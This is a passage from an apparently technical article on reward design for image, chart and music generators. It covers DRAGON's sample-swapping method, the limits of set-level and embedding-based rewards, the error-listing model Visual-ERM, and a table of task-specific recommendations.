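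Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGON*, assign credit by swapping samples between two sets. Applied to pictures of a dog, with the number of different poses as the reward, their method would work as follows:

1. The model draws two pictures for each of four prompts, one for each set. The first set shows the dog sitting, sitting, lying and standing, and the second shows it sitting, running, sitting and sitting.
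2. The first set has three poses and the second has two, so the first becomes the positive set.
3. The program tries to swap each pair of pictures. Exchanging the second pair brings the running dog into the positive set and raises its count to four, so the program keeps that swap. Exchanging the third or fourth pair would lower the count, so the program rejects those swaps.
4. Training makes the positive set more probable and the negative set, which now shows four sitting dogs, less probable.

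Sitting appears once in the positive set and four times in the negative set, so the model learns to draw it less often rather than never.

Bai and colleagues tested the method on music, using 20 different rewards, including Fréchet distances and a diversity score. On average, the trained model beat the baseline on its target reward 81% of the time. With a suitable set of examples, it also won about 61% of listeners' votes on quality, even though it was trained without human ratings. The method should also work for images, but these experiments don't test that.

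Rewarding a set of images takes more data and computation than calculating a single cosine. Li and colleagues need as many real images as generated ones, and they must recompute the distance after every replacement. Five photographs of a user's dog would be far too few to estimate the spread of high-dimensional embeddings. A good score for the set can also hide a bad picture, because all the images replaced together receive the same reward. The distance also misses any differences that its encoder doesn't capture. A diversity score alone would be unsafe too, since different patterns of noise could count as variety.

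### A model that names the errors

When the reward misses errors in text and data values, the best-supported repair is a multimodal model that compares two images and lists their differences. Visual-ERM, a model of this kind, did better than the DINO reward on charts, tables and vector graphics. Developers can also use the list for diagnosis by counting how often each kind of error occurs as the reward rises.

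Most of the effort in using a model like Visual-ERM goes into preparing it, which requires a large collection of annotated image pairs. Visual-ERM also misses many errors, so training can still favour charts that contain them. A developer who uses such a model for training therefore needs a separate check, such as a program that compares the axis labels with those in the reference code. Such a model also doesn't encourage variety, because it compares each output with a single reference.

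An option that takes less compute is to keep the angle as the reward and use the larger, error-naming model only for inspection. In a step with 2,048 rollouts, it could examine the 50 with the highest scores, which training reinforces most. This would detect many exploits but wouldn't correct them.

### Choosing by task

The recommendations below combine the published results with inferences from them. Nobody has tested each row as a complete recipe.

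| Task | Use of the angle | What to add | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a chart | One term, for shapes and rough layout | A check of labels and values in the code, or a model that names errors | Wrong labels among the highest-scoring charts; quality of the charts separately from the share of programs that run |
| Copying a table | None | A model that names errors in the rendered table | Wrong digits and missing cells |
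| Copying an icon or logo | Useful while the model still makes large mistakes | Pixel and outline terms; early stopping | Pixel error and LPIPS, both measured on held-out drawings |
| Drawing from a caption | Similarity between drawing and caption; little benefit from a single reference image | Removal of written text before scoring; a model that answers questions about the drawing | Captions written into the picture; loss of variety |
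| One subject in new scenes | A minimum requirement, with no reward for exceeding it | Separate rewards for following the prompt and changing the pose | The reference-to-reference level; repeated poses |
| General image generation with many good examples | None as a target for individual pictures | A classifier on frozen features, or a reward on whole sets | A second encoder, average brightness and the similarity between samples |
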